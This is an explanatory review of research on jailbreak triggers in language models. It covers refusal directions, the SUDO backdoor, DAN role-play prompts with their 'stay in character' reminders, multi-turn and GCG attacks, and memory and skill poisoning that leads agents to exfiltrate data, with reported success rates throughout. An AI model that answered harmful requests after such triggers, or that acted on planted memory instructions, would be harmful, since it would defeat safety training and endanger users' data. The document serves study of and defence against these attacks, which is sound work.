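# Short triggers that reactivate a jailbroken state in a language model

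## What it means to reactivate a jailbroken state

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that predict how a text continues. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks leave the model in a jailbroken state, in which it keeps answering many such requests. If the model later goes back to refusing, a short word or phrase can sometimes bring the jailbroken state back. This return to compliance is called reactivation, and the word or phrase is the trigger. The set-up is the earlier text, saved record or training that makes the trigger work.

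An ordinary language model has no internal switch that stays flipped between messages, though the word "state" suggests one. What it means to reactivate a jailbroken state depends largely on where that state is stored.

### Prediction, refusal and jailbreaks

Before a model reads a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_i$, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The software picks the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, then appends it to the text and runs the model again. The context is everything the model reads before it writes its next token: the operator's system instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, the latest message and the reply so far.

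The model generates a refusal through this loop, just as it does any other reply. After a harmful request, the opening words of an apology are very likely, and once the model has generated them, the most likely continuation is the rest of a refusal.

That pattern comes from training. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) divides the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, into four stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on sample conversations so that it replies as a chat assistant. They then have the model write two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one, for instance the less harmful. They use many of these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives higher scores to the kind of response people preferred. Finally, they adjust the chat model so that its responses earn high scores.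 This procedure shifts next-token probabilities across many situations. It doesn't add a separate rule inside the model that checks each request against a list, though providers can run filters as separate programs around the model. A refusal is therefore a learned tendency that a different context can weaken.

Testers measure how far a model's refusal has weakened by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Papers differ in how they decide which replies count as answers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This catches memorised refusals but does not show whether the remaining replies are harmful or even coherent, so they also had a second model classify each reply as safe or unsafe. Park, Kim and colleagues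 (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, used GPT-4 as the judge. Success rates from different papers are hard to compare unless the judge and the test requests were the same.

*Latent Jailbreak* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "latent jailbreak" for a harmful instruction hidden inside a harmless task such as translation. This is unrelated to a dormant jailbroken state that a trigger reactivates.

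### Where a state can be stored

Using a model does not change its weights, the numbers set during training, and the model carries no hidden memory from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer guide to its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the caller sends the full conversation history with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". A chatbot appears to remember earlier messages because the application includes them in the model's input again.

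Some services now store the conversation history on the provider's side. Anthropic's message threads, which are in beta, let the caller send only the new messages, and a thread expires five minutes after its last request. This changes where the history is stored but doesn't give the model a memory. OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens in a conversation continued this way as input, which is consistent with the model processing the whole history each time. Providers also cache intermediate results for the beginning of a long text, which avoids repeating computation but adds no information.

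A jailbroken state must therefore be stored in either the text the model reads or its weights. Text reaches the model by two routes that matter for defence, so the state can be stored in three places.

The conversation itself is the most obvious place to store a jailbroken state. If the set-up is in an earlier turn, the model reads it again before every later reply, even long after it has gone back to refusing. The history can also be fabricated, because Anthropic lets callers write earlier assistant messages themselves. An application that accepts a history from its users could therefore give the model a record of compliance that never happened. Starting a new conversation clears this history.

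Saved or retrieved text comes from outside the conversation, as when a program fetches a document, a search result or a note about the user and inserts it into the context. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's earlier system saved memories in response to strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip, and since April 2025 a background process has also curated memories from past chats. OpenAI warns on a help page that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory made from it. A new conversation may therefore include the set-up from the first message.

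A jailbroken state can be stored in a model's weights, where no user can clear it. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has trained or edited into the weights and that appears only when a trigger is present. People usually plant one by poisoning the training data with examples altered to teach the model to associate the trigger with the wanted behaviour. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary safety tests tend to miss the backdoor. Most backdoors that researchers had built in language models before 2023 had narrow targets, such as negative remarks about one named entity, but Rando and Tramèr planted one whose trigger, the word "SUDO", was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests of any kind. Every copy of the weights contains the backdoor, which affects every conversation in which the trigger appears. Removing it requires changing the weights or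 replacing the model.

A short string can also jailbreak a model without any set-up, as adversarial suffixes found by optimisation programs sometimes do. A definition of reactivation has to exclude such strings.

### The refusal direction

Wherever the set-up is stored, its effect has to pass through the model's internal activations, which researchers can measure. At each layer, the model represents each token by an activation, a long list of numbers that one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Attention and other components add to these numbers layer by layer, and the final values determine the next-token probabilities.

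Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the template tokens, the markers that a chat format places between the user's instruction and the model's reply. Write $x(t)$ for the activation that instruction $t$ produces at one chosen layer and position, $H$ for the harmful set and $S$ for the harmless set. The refusal direction is the difference between the two means:

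$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} x(t)$$

Each layer and position gives its own candidate. The researchers tested the candidates on separate instructions and kept the one that worked best. Removing it had to stop the model from refusing, and adding it had to make the model refuse, with as little effect on other behaviour as possible.

Adding means replacing $x$ by $x + r$ at a single layer, which pushes the activation of a harmless request towards the region where harmful requests usually lie. Removing means subtracting the part of the activation that points along $r$. With $\hat r$ for the same direction scaled to length one, the operation is

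$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

at every layer and token. In a toy space of two dimensions with $\hat r = (1, 0)$, the activation $(3, 2)$ becomes $(0, 2)$: the first number disappears and the second stays.

In 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests that they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B, a small Google model, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because, it said, yoga could be dangerous. Changing this one component changed the behaviour, so the link between the activations and refusals is causal, not just a correlation.

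They also showed that editing the weights to remove the direction has exactly the same effect as removing it while the model runs. This produces a jailbroken state with no trigger, but the context still affected how often the model complied. Llama-2 7B with edited weights answered 79.9% of the harmful requests in a standard test without its default system prompt, and 22.6% with it. The three Qwen models in the same comparison were much less sensitive to the system prompt, and the wording of the prompts did not seem to explain the whole difference.

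Later work still describes refusal in terms of directions, but finds more than one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of taking a difference of means. They found cones of directions that all control refusal, and several directions that work independently of each other. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests, which ranged from harmful ones to questions too incomplete to answer. The directions differed clearly, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (identical directions would give 1). Yet adding any of them had much the same effect. Models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal.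 Removing the safety direction still left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on requests that models decline for reasons other than harm. One direction is therefore an adequate summary for the requests that matter in a jailbreak, but not a complete description of how refusal works.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues allowed that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) offers evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Activations at the end of the instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the end of the template tokens that follow it clustered by whether the model refused. Without those template tokens, Llama-3 8B refused 58.9% of harmful instructions instead of 96.0%. A model in a jailbroken state may therefore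 still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

Movement along such directions can be reversed. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examined the prefill jailbreak, in which an attacker writes the opening of the model's reply and the model continues it. (Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation reject prefilled replies, according to Anthropic.) The researchers took the difference between the model's activations in a plain run, where it refused, and in an attacked run, where it complied. Adding this difference over the first half of the attacked reply raised refusal from about 0% to 74% on requests not used to compute it. Adding a random vector of equal size restored no refusals.

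These measurements might reveal a reactivated state before the model has written a word. Park and colleagues tried something close to this on Llama-2-13B. They kept one set of jailbreak texts fixed, varied only the system prompt among a default and five personality descriptions, and trained a simple classifier on the activations just before the reply began. The classifier separated successful from failed jailbreaks with a score of 0.97, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The average position of the activations along one axis under each system prompt also correlated with that prompt's attack success rate, at 0.94. That correlation rests on only six system prompts, and it fell to 0.61 when the researchers applied the same axis to a different collection of prompts. They do not claim that the axis causes the outcomes.

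All of this evidence comes from models, mostly small ones, whose activations the researchers could read. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses a difference of means on two somewhat newer open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Arditi and colleagues cautioned that their result might not apply to the leading proprietary systems.

### Four rates

A single success rate cannot establish reactivation. Suppose a model answers 70% of harmful requests after somebody types a certain phrase. The phrase might work on any fresh copy of the model, or the model might never have stopped complying after the set-up. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs four attack success rates on the same kind of request:

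- $p_{00}$, for the bare request, with neither set-up nor trigger
- $p_{10}$, after the set-up has lapsed, with no trigger
- $p_{01}$, for the trigger alone
- $p_{11}$, for the trigger after the set-up has lapsed

The reactivation effect is

$$R = p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00}$$

which one can also write as $(p_{11} - p_{10}) - (p_{01} - p_{00})$: what the trigger adds when the set-up is in place, minus what it adds when there is no set-up.

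In an invented example, a model answers 1% of harmful requests with neither set-up nor trigger, 5% after the set-up has lapsed, 2% with the trigger alone and 70% with both. Then $R = 0.70 - 0.05 - 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.64$, so with both in place the model answers 64 more requests in every hundred than expected from the separate effects of set-up and trigger. If the trigger instead works by itself, with $p_{01} = 0.70$ and $p_{11} = 0.72$, the success rate with both is almost the same, but $R$ is $-0.02$ and the tester has found an ordinary jailbreak.

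A high $p_{10}$ suggests persistence, meaning that the model keeps complying without a trigger. If the model still answers 60% of requests after the set-up, and the other rates are the same as in the first example, $R$ drops to 0.09. The model has not gone back to refusing, so the trigger has little compliance to restore.

| Case | $p_{00}$ | $p_{10}$ | $p_{01}$ | $p_{11}$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
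| Reactivation (invented) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| String that works alone (invented) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Persistence (invented) | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Llama-2-7B, Park and colleagues | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The last row is a real measurement, and it shows why a large $R$ is necessary but not sufficient. Park and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B answered none of 50 harmful requests when asked plainly, with or without a personality description in the system prompt. A fixed jailbreak text succeeded on 2% of the requests under the default system prompt and on 58% under a description of a conscientious personality. The description and the jailbreak text clearly work together, but the description stayed in the context throughout and never produced compliance by itself, so no jailbroken state had lapsed or returned. The jailbreak text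 was also a full attack that a search program had tuned, not a short trigger. To claim reactivation from a conversation or a saved record, a tester has to see the model comply after the set-up and then refuse again before applying the trigger.

The formula comes from epidemiology, where it measures whether two exposures together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) applies it to lung cancer. The risk was 0.0011 with neither exposure, 0.0095 with smoking alone, 0.0067 with asbestos alone and 0.0450 with both, which gives an additive interaction of 0.0299. The tutorial also shows that changing the scale can reverse the conclusion. Dividing the joint risk ratio by the product of the two separate risk ratios gives 0.78 for the same data. A value of 1 would mean no interaction, so on this scale the joint effect is smaller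 than expected.

The additive scale is better for triggers because it counts additional harmful answers, which matter to a defender, and it still works when a rate is zero. In the Llama-2-7B case, the multiplicative scale would require dividing zero by zero. The additive scale is less informative when the trigger alone has a high success rate. If that rate is 70%, the combination can add at most 30 percentage points, and with the other rates from the invented example, $R$ could not exceed 0.26. A small $R$ with a high $p_{01}$ is therefore weak evidence that the set-up contributes nothing. If a tester draws a separate hundred requests for each rate, an $R$ of $-0.02$ also can't be distinguished from zero, because chance could produce a difference that small. Anyone who reports $R$ should also report the four rates.

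With a backdoor, the set-up is the training, so changing the conversation cannot remove it. The comparison therefore needs two models, with $p_{10}$ and $p_{11}$ measured on the suspect model and $p_{00}$ and $p_{01}$ on a clean copy trained the same way but without the poisoned examples. Lapsing also has a looser meaning here, since a backdoored model may refuse normally from its release until somebody first enters the trigger. Rando and Tramèr could make the comparison for their reward models because they had trained both versions, and adding the trigger did not affect the ones trained only on clean data. Somebody who downloads a finished model seldom has a clean copy. The difference $p_{11} - p_{10}$ can then show that a string unlocks this model, but not whether anyone planted the trigger.

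## States held in the conversation

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began to share role-play prompts that told it to act as "DAN", short for "do anything now", a character with no rules. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They grouped the prompts into 131 families by similar wording. The family around the original DAN prompt was the earliest of the large families and the most widely spread. Its first prompt appeared on 8 January 2023, less than six weeks after ChatGPT's release.

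The people who wrote these prompts expected the model to drop the role at some point. The most typical DAN prompt describes the character, then tells the model that if it slips out of character, the user will send a short reminder and it should correct itself. The prompt also sets up a game in which the model starts with ten points, loses five for each refusal and wins five for each answer in character. The score exists only as text that the model reads. "Character" and "tokens" (the prompt's word for the points) are among the ten terms most typical of this family of prompts, so the reminder and the game were probably common in it.

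The role description is the set-up here, and the request to stay in character is meant as the trigger. Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and combined each prompt with 390 forbidden questions. On GPT-3.5 the average success rate was 68.5%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. Because every question came with a complete jailbreak prompt, these figures measure the effect of the set-up and don't show whether the trigger works. Even without a jailbreak, five of the six models answered between 41% and 60% of the questions on average, partly because the list included requests for legal opinions and financial advice.

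The DAN family stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching its models. On the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the tested prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. But when the researchers changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%, so the new protection seems to have depended partly on familiar wording.

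### Why a short reminder can work

At turn $t$ of a chat, the model reads

$$C_t = (s, u_1, r_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, u_t)$$

where $s$ stands for the system instructions, each $u$ for a user message and each $r$ for one of the model's replies. Suppose that $u_1$ is a role description of 426 tokens, the average length in the DAN family. The replies $r_1$ to $r_3$ are answers in character, $r_4$ is a refusal, and $u_5$ is a reminder of five tokens followed by a new request. The reminder is a tiny part of $C_5$, but the role description and three compliant answers are in there too. The trigger can be this short because the jailbreak is still in the context and the reminder only has to point to it.

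The model's earlier compliant answers probably help the trigger work, because language models continue patterns. An assistant that has already answered three forbidden questions in a conversation is more likely to answer a fourth. The set-up has also described refusal as a mistake, so when the trigger follows a refusal, correcting that refusal fits the story better than refusing again.

In a new chat, the same five tokens refer to nothing, so a request that includes them should succeed about as often as the bare request. Pasting the whole role description again would be a second jailbreak, so its success would not be evidence of reactivation.

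A simpler explanation is that asking again sometimes works by chance, because the software usually samples replies at random. If a model that has dropped the role still complies with 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, at least one of two attempts will succeed 36% of the time. A user's online report of one success after a reminder doesn't rule this out.

### What ends the state

A new chat ends the state unless saved memory restores the set-up. A long chat can have a similar effect if the application drops the oldest messages once the conversation exceeds the context window. The role description is among the first text removed, so a later reminder has less to refer to. Refusals can also weaken the state, since each one becomes part of the context for the model's next reply.

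Li, Zhang and colleagues tested how much conversation history matters in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026). Their method, STAR, used role-play conversations of up to seven turns. They tried it on five models and had GPT-4o judge the replies, counting a conversation as a failure if any reply fully answered the harmful request. On 50 requests, the failure rate was 94.5% for GPT-4o, 96.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 74.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 89.0% and 85.5% for two sizes of Llama 3. The best of three single-message attacks reached 70.5% on GPT-4o and 39.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

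To test whether the history caused the high failure rates seen in conversation, Li and colleagues kept the final query fixed and edited what came before it. Compliance fell substantially when they shuffled the earlier scenes, and it also fell when they cut each scene to 30% or 50% of its length. The final query alone therefore cannot explain the compliance.

They also inserted a refusal into the history, which lowered compliance wherever they put it, especially when it came late or replaced the opening scene. This is probably the study's most important result for reactivation. When a model goes back to refusing, its refusal stays in the context and makes the next one more likely, so a trigger has to overcome it. An interface that lets the user delete or regenerate the refusal removes this obstacle.

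Keeping only the last two scenes gave lower compliance than keeping only the last one, so more history did not always mean more compliance. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle of a conversation acts as noise once its opening is gone. Cutting scenes may also have lowered compliance simply by making the dialogue less coherent, and the same concern applies to the shuffled versions.

Accumulated history made these failures more common, but their claim that the failures fundamentally rely on it seems too strong. In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, they removed the history entirely, so that each turn became an isolated query. The success rate fell by 25.5%, the largest drop from any change they made. But the full method had succeeded on 94% of the requests in the same dataset with the same model, so about 70% would still have succeeded without the history, whether the 25.5% means percentage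 points or a proportion.

The activations show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues projected Llama 3 8B's activations onto the refusal direction, where a high value goes with refusing. At the final layer the value was 2.35 for the original harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of the conversation, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third. About 94% of the fall happens in the first turn, so it looks more like a jump when the role-play begins, followed by a small further slide, than the steady drift away from refusal that they describe. A low value is also a poor sign of a jailbreak by itself because, as the researchers point out, harmless technical discussions and creative writing produce low values too.

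### Compliance that carries over to other requests

If a conversation holds a jailbroken state, the model should also answer requests that the original attack did not target. Yang, Xiao and colleagues tested this on 14 open models and Claude 3 Sonnet in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025, first drafted in June 2024). They attacked each model with 320 harmful requests, then continued each conversation with a plain question that contained no attack. They tried ten unrelated harmful questions after every first request, whether or not the attack had succeeded, and eleven related follow-ups only after a success.

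For four different attacks, the average success rate on the second turn was 20% to 29% for unrelated questions and 53% to 65% for related ones. Rates varied widely between models. Llama 2 13B answered 1% to 3% of unrelated questions, while Zephyr, a small open model, answered 65% to 72%. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 3% to 11%, after attacks that the researchers had tuned on a different model.

The figures for related questions are weak evidence of a general jailbroken state, because a harmful answer was already in the context and a model that has begun to explain something will usually continue. One of the follow-ups was simply "tell me more". The unrelated questions are a better test, but there is no success rate for the same questions in a fresh chat, so it is unclear how many Zephyr would have answered anyway.

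Some second questions also succeeded after the first attack had failed. Yang and colleagues put this at 9% to 11% on average, so a successful jailbreak in the first turn cannot be the cause of every success in the second. Their numbers allow a more useful comparison, though. Let $a$ be the share of first attacks that succeeded, $T$ the success rate over all unrelated second questions and $f$ the rate after a failed first attack. The rate after a successful first attack is then

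$$\frac{T - (1-a)f}{a}$$

This assumes that the published $f$ is a share of the questions that followed a failure, which fits the counts implied by the other figures. The table applies the formula to GCG, an attack in which a program searches for a string of tokens to add to the request.

| Model | First attacks that succeeded | Unrelated second questions answered, overall | After a failed first attack | After a successful first attack (calculated) |
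|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9% | 3.8% | 1.6% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3% | 10.5% | 7.1% | 28% |
| Vicuna 7B | 61.9% | 16.8% | 7.2% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.5% | 40.1% | 11.5% | 54% |
| Zephyr 7B | 68.8% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 85% |

In all five models, an unrelated question was at least three times as likely to get a harmful answer after a successful attack as after a failed one. Since the researchers sampled the second questions separately from the first, easier questions are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The gap is better evidence of persistence than the published averages, but it might come from the attack string and not from the compliant reply. A string that worked once may be stronger than one that failed, and it remains in the context for the second question. Without a fresh-chat baseline, we also can't tell whether compliance raises later compliance, a refusal lowers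 it, or both. Li and colleagues' results with inserted refusals suggest that refusals account for at least some of the gap.

Yang and colleagues also report a "gain", the share of the 320 questions that a model answered in the second turn but had not answered in the first. It averaged between 9% and 12%, and they call it a free lunch for the attacker. Repeated attempts can easily inflate this number, because each question appeared about ten times as a follow-up and one success was enough to count it. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, ten attempts would give a gain of 9.6% with no lasting jailbroken state. The gain nearly doubled on two models when the researchers raised the number of follow-ups from 10 to 200. They take this as a sign that their first figure was a lower bound, but more attempts would raise the gain even without a lasting state.

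Longer conversations also suggest that the state persists. After GCG attacks, Llama 2 7B answered 78% of third-turn questions, 80% of fourth-turn questions and 67% of fifth-turn questions. These rates seem to cover only conversations in which the model had already answered the second question, which were under 4% of conversations with this model.

### Ordinary roles that change what an attack can do

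The set-up need not look like an attack. In an experiment from August 2026, Park and colleagues tested three attacks on seven open models, using the default system prompt and five others that described a personality. They prepared each attack under the default prompt and then left it unchanged. With Llama-2-7B, the same attack text succeeded on 2% of requests under one system prompt and 58% under another. At least one personality made the attack more successful in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack.

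A personality could also protect the model. One attack succeeded on 54% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B under the default prompt, but on only 2% when the system prompt described an agreeable person. No trait was reliably safe or dangerous. The conscientious personality that had raised the success rate to 58% made no difference to Llama-2-7B under a second attack, which succeeded on 16% of requests with or without it. Role prompts that users share for everyday work also had large effects. On Llama-2-13B, the attack succeeded on 14% of requests by default, 64% when the prompt described a philosophy tutor, and 4% when it described a performance engineer.

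The most striking result, the 58%, did not hold on two other collections of harmful requests, where the same attack never succeeded against Llama-2-7B under any of the six prompts. The original description of an agreeable person lowered the success rate on Llama-2-13B from the default 14% to 6%, but ten paraphrases of it averaged 18.4%. Paraphrasing did not, however, change the ranking of the five personalities. So there is good evidence that a harmless-looking context can change how well an attack works, but much less that anyone can predict the size or even the direction of the change.

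Without an attack, the success rate was 0% under every system prompt. A tester who checked the six personalities with only plain harmful requests would have concluded that personality made no difference. A success rate of zero before the trigger therefore does not rule out a set-up in the context.

The close match that Park and colleagues found between activations and success rates needs similar caution, because some of it is nearly automatic. A system prompt under which more attacks succeed contributes more activations from the successful side, which pulls its average toward that side. Their classifier's performance on system prompts it was not trained on is a stronger test. It scored 0.89 on the everyday role prompts, so its axis seems to capture something more general than the five personalities. The test covered one model and one attack.

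### Return after a refusal

None of the studies reported here measures reactivation after a lapse. Shen and colleagues tested whole jailbreak prompts. Yang and colleagues followed successful attacks with new questions, which measures persistence. Park and colleagues set the state with a system prompt and didn't test one that had built up through dialogue. Li and colleagues came closest by putting a refusal into a history that otherwise led to compliance, but they wrote the refusal themselves and sent no trigger after it.

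The findings are mixed. The set-up stays in the context after a refusal, so a reminder can refer back to it, but the refusal itself lowers later compliance. Which effect is larger probably depends on the model and on how many times it has refused. The quickest test would be to take conversations in which the jailbroken state has just lapsed, send the reminder in half and an unrelated remark of the same length in the other half, and then repeat the request.

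There is also little evidence about newer models. The conversation studies above used models from 2023 to early 2025, and later safety training may have changed how models respond to a long history. Newer models are still sensitive to context in general. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests for ten rounds. Afterwards, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. The safety requests were ones on which two models had disagreed about whether to help, so a model could shift towards either refusing or complying. A conversation can therefore plausibly still change a newer model's refusals, but the study did not measure jailbreaks.

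### What a jailbroken model can still do

A success rate doesn't measure how good the answers are. Earlier researchers had found that elaborate jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, a loss they called the jailbreak tax. If the tax were high, a reactivated state would matter less, because the attacker would get a less capable model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a May 2026 study by Anthropic researchers (Zhu, Wang and colleagues), measured the tax with 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The study used five multiple-choice tests, mostly in biology, and compared each model's score under a jailbreak with its normal score. The loss is relative to the normal score, so a fall from 80% to 72% correct is a loss of 10%.

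Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five models, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance when jailbroken. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort. Much of the loss came from ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used and which weaker models often failed to decode. The models more capable than Haiku lost less than 10% under jailbreaks that relied on role-play or inserted instructions. A DAN-style role description is a jailbreak of this kind, so a capable model held in such a role would probably lose little of its ability.

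The loss also varied by task, averaging 21.8% across the models on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that depended most on recall. Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to cause larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between added tokens and loss. A long conversation might therefore weaken the model it has jailbroken, but Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and did not build up a state over many turns. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by about 40%. The small loss on exam questions may therefore understate the loss on longer tasks.

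## States held in saved memory and retrieved text

Starting a new chat clears the conversation, but many assistants also keep a record between chats, and a jailbreak set-up can survive there. *PersistBench* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all carry user preferences and past interactions from one session to the next. Agents, programs in which a language model uses tools such as email or a file system, often write notes for their own later use.

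### Write, read, act

During or after a session, the model or a background process writes something to a store, usually as short text notes. In a later session, software reads some of these notes into the context, and the model acts on what it finds there. In the notation used for conversations, the first context of the new session is

$$C_1 = (s, m, u_1)$$

where $m$ is the text taken from the store. The earlier messages and replies are gone, but $m$ can preserve their effect. For a stored set-up to work, all three steps have to succeed:

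$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{write}) \times P(\text{read} \mid \text{write}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{read})$$

If the write, the read and the action each succeed 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 51% of the time. A defender can check the write and reject a doubtful note, check the read and leave out notes that are irrelevant or come from an untrusted source, or check the action and ask the user before the agent sends money or data. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) evaluated the whole chain for an attack in which a manipulated document or web page makes an assistant store a false memory about its user. Such a memory can go unused at first and then resurface in several later conversations.

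Saved memory may also carry the set-up into a new session without any earlier refusals, which would have made further refusals more likely. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models and found that a model could refuse a malicious instruction but still leave it in memory, where a later session or a weaker model might act on it. Some agents deleted the malicious text or added a security rule, while others moved risky instructions to a more trusted location.

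A saved note can misstate what happened even without an attacker. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, that had made proposals their users never acknowledged. The agents recorded 86% to 100% of the proposals they retained as confirmed information or facts about the user. The experiment did not involve jailbreaks, but a compliant answer from a jailbroken chat might likewise return from memory as something the user seemed to have approved.

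### How often a stored set-up works later

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed STAR, report the most detailed figures in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*. They tested seven models on 1,896 cases with simulated tools. While handling an ordinary request, an agent encountered an attacker's text in a tool's output. The attacker wanted the text to take effect during a later, equally ordinary request, which served as the trigger. The text could persist in the conversation, in memory or in a "skill", a reusable file of instructions for a type of task.

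An attack counted as successful if the agent took the specific action the attacker wanted, such as sending private data to the attacker's address. A program checked the tool calls against rules written for each case. Two people independently reviewed 100 sampled cases and both judged the same 9 rules incorrect, so differences of a few points between success rates deserve little weight.

The most striking result came from Qwen3.5-Plus, an Alibaba model, when the attacker planted an instruction in its memory. The agent wrote the instruction to memory in 85.8% of all runs. Among those runs, the trigger worked in the same session in 41.0%, and a new session added 44.6 percentage points.

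The percentages imply that 139 of the 162 runs produced a successful write, and that 57 of those led to a successful attack in the same session. The researchers gave the other 82 another trigger in a fresh session, and 62 of them succeeded. In total, 119 of the 139 successful writes (85.6%) led to a successful attack. Across all runs, the success rate rose from 35% to 73%.

The table shows this result with four others from the same experiment. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, gives the share of retried cases that succeeded in the new session. Qwen3.5-Flash is another model in the same family.

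| Model and store | Planted content | Written (% of runs) | Worked in same session (% of writes) | Added by new session (points) | Retries that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus, memory | Instruction | 85.8 | 41.0 | 44.6 | 76% |
| Plus, memory | False fact | 81.3 | 60.7 | 33.6 | 85% |
| Plus, skill | Instruction | 90.7 | 27.2 | 1.4 | 2% |
| Flash, memory | Instruction | 43.8 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 11% |
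| Flash, memory | False fact | 65.3 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 41% |

The gain of 44.6 points is the largest of the twelve in the study, which covered two models, two stores and three attack strategies. The median was about 3 points. A stored attack can clearly still work in a new session, but it does not usually double the success rate.

The 76% success rate among retried cases is also odd, since all of them had just failed. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, because the researchers set the models to pick the most probable token each time. Perhaps the old session still contained material that made the agent cautious, while the new session contained only the note. To test this, the researchers would also have had to give the failed cases a second trigger in the old session, which they did not do. They did not repeat the successful attacks in a new session either, so the cumulative figure counts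 cases that succeeded at least once in up to two attempts.

The experiment also made the agent likely to read the planted text, because its standing instructions told it to review its whole memory at the start of every interaction. An assistant that retrieves only notes related to the request might miss the planted text more often.

Across the seven models, planted instructions succeeded in 32.4% of runs through memory, compared with 8.8% when the attacker tried to get the model to act immediately. GPT-5.4 carried out planted instructions in 35.2% of runs through memory, but never when the instruction stayed in the conversation. Each store had its own fixed attack wording, so these gaps may partly reflect the wording. Still, a test within one conversation would not have revealed GPT-5.4's weakness.

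Stored content also lost its effect more slowly than content in the conversation. Over 20 interactions with Qwen3.5-Plus, the success rate for a planted false fact fell from 62.7% to 40.7% when the fact stayed in the conversation, from 49.3% to 42.7% when it was in memory, and from 68.5% to 63.1% when it was in a skill.

A low success rate does not always mean that a model is safe. Li and colleagues also tested four sizes of the open Qwen3 model. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, never carried out an instruction planted in its memory, while the largest, with 32 billion, did so in 11.7% of runs. The researchers suggest that the smaller models may be worse at using memory.

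### Ordinary remarks as triggers

The kind of trigger made a large difference, though the researchers compared kinds only for instructions left in the conversation, not for instructions saved in memory. In the standard version, using a particular tool was meant to set off the instruction, and this worked in 12% of cases on both Qwen models. They then added an ordinary remark to the later request without changing the task.

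| Trigger | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a tool | 12% | 12% |
| Remark about time | 88% | 82% |
| Remark about feelings | 86% | 76% |
| Place or keyword | 72% | 64% |
| Two cues together | 78% | 72% |

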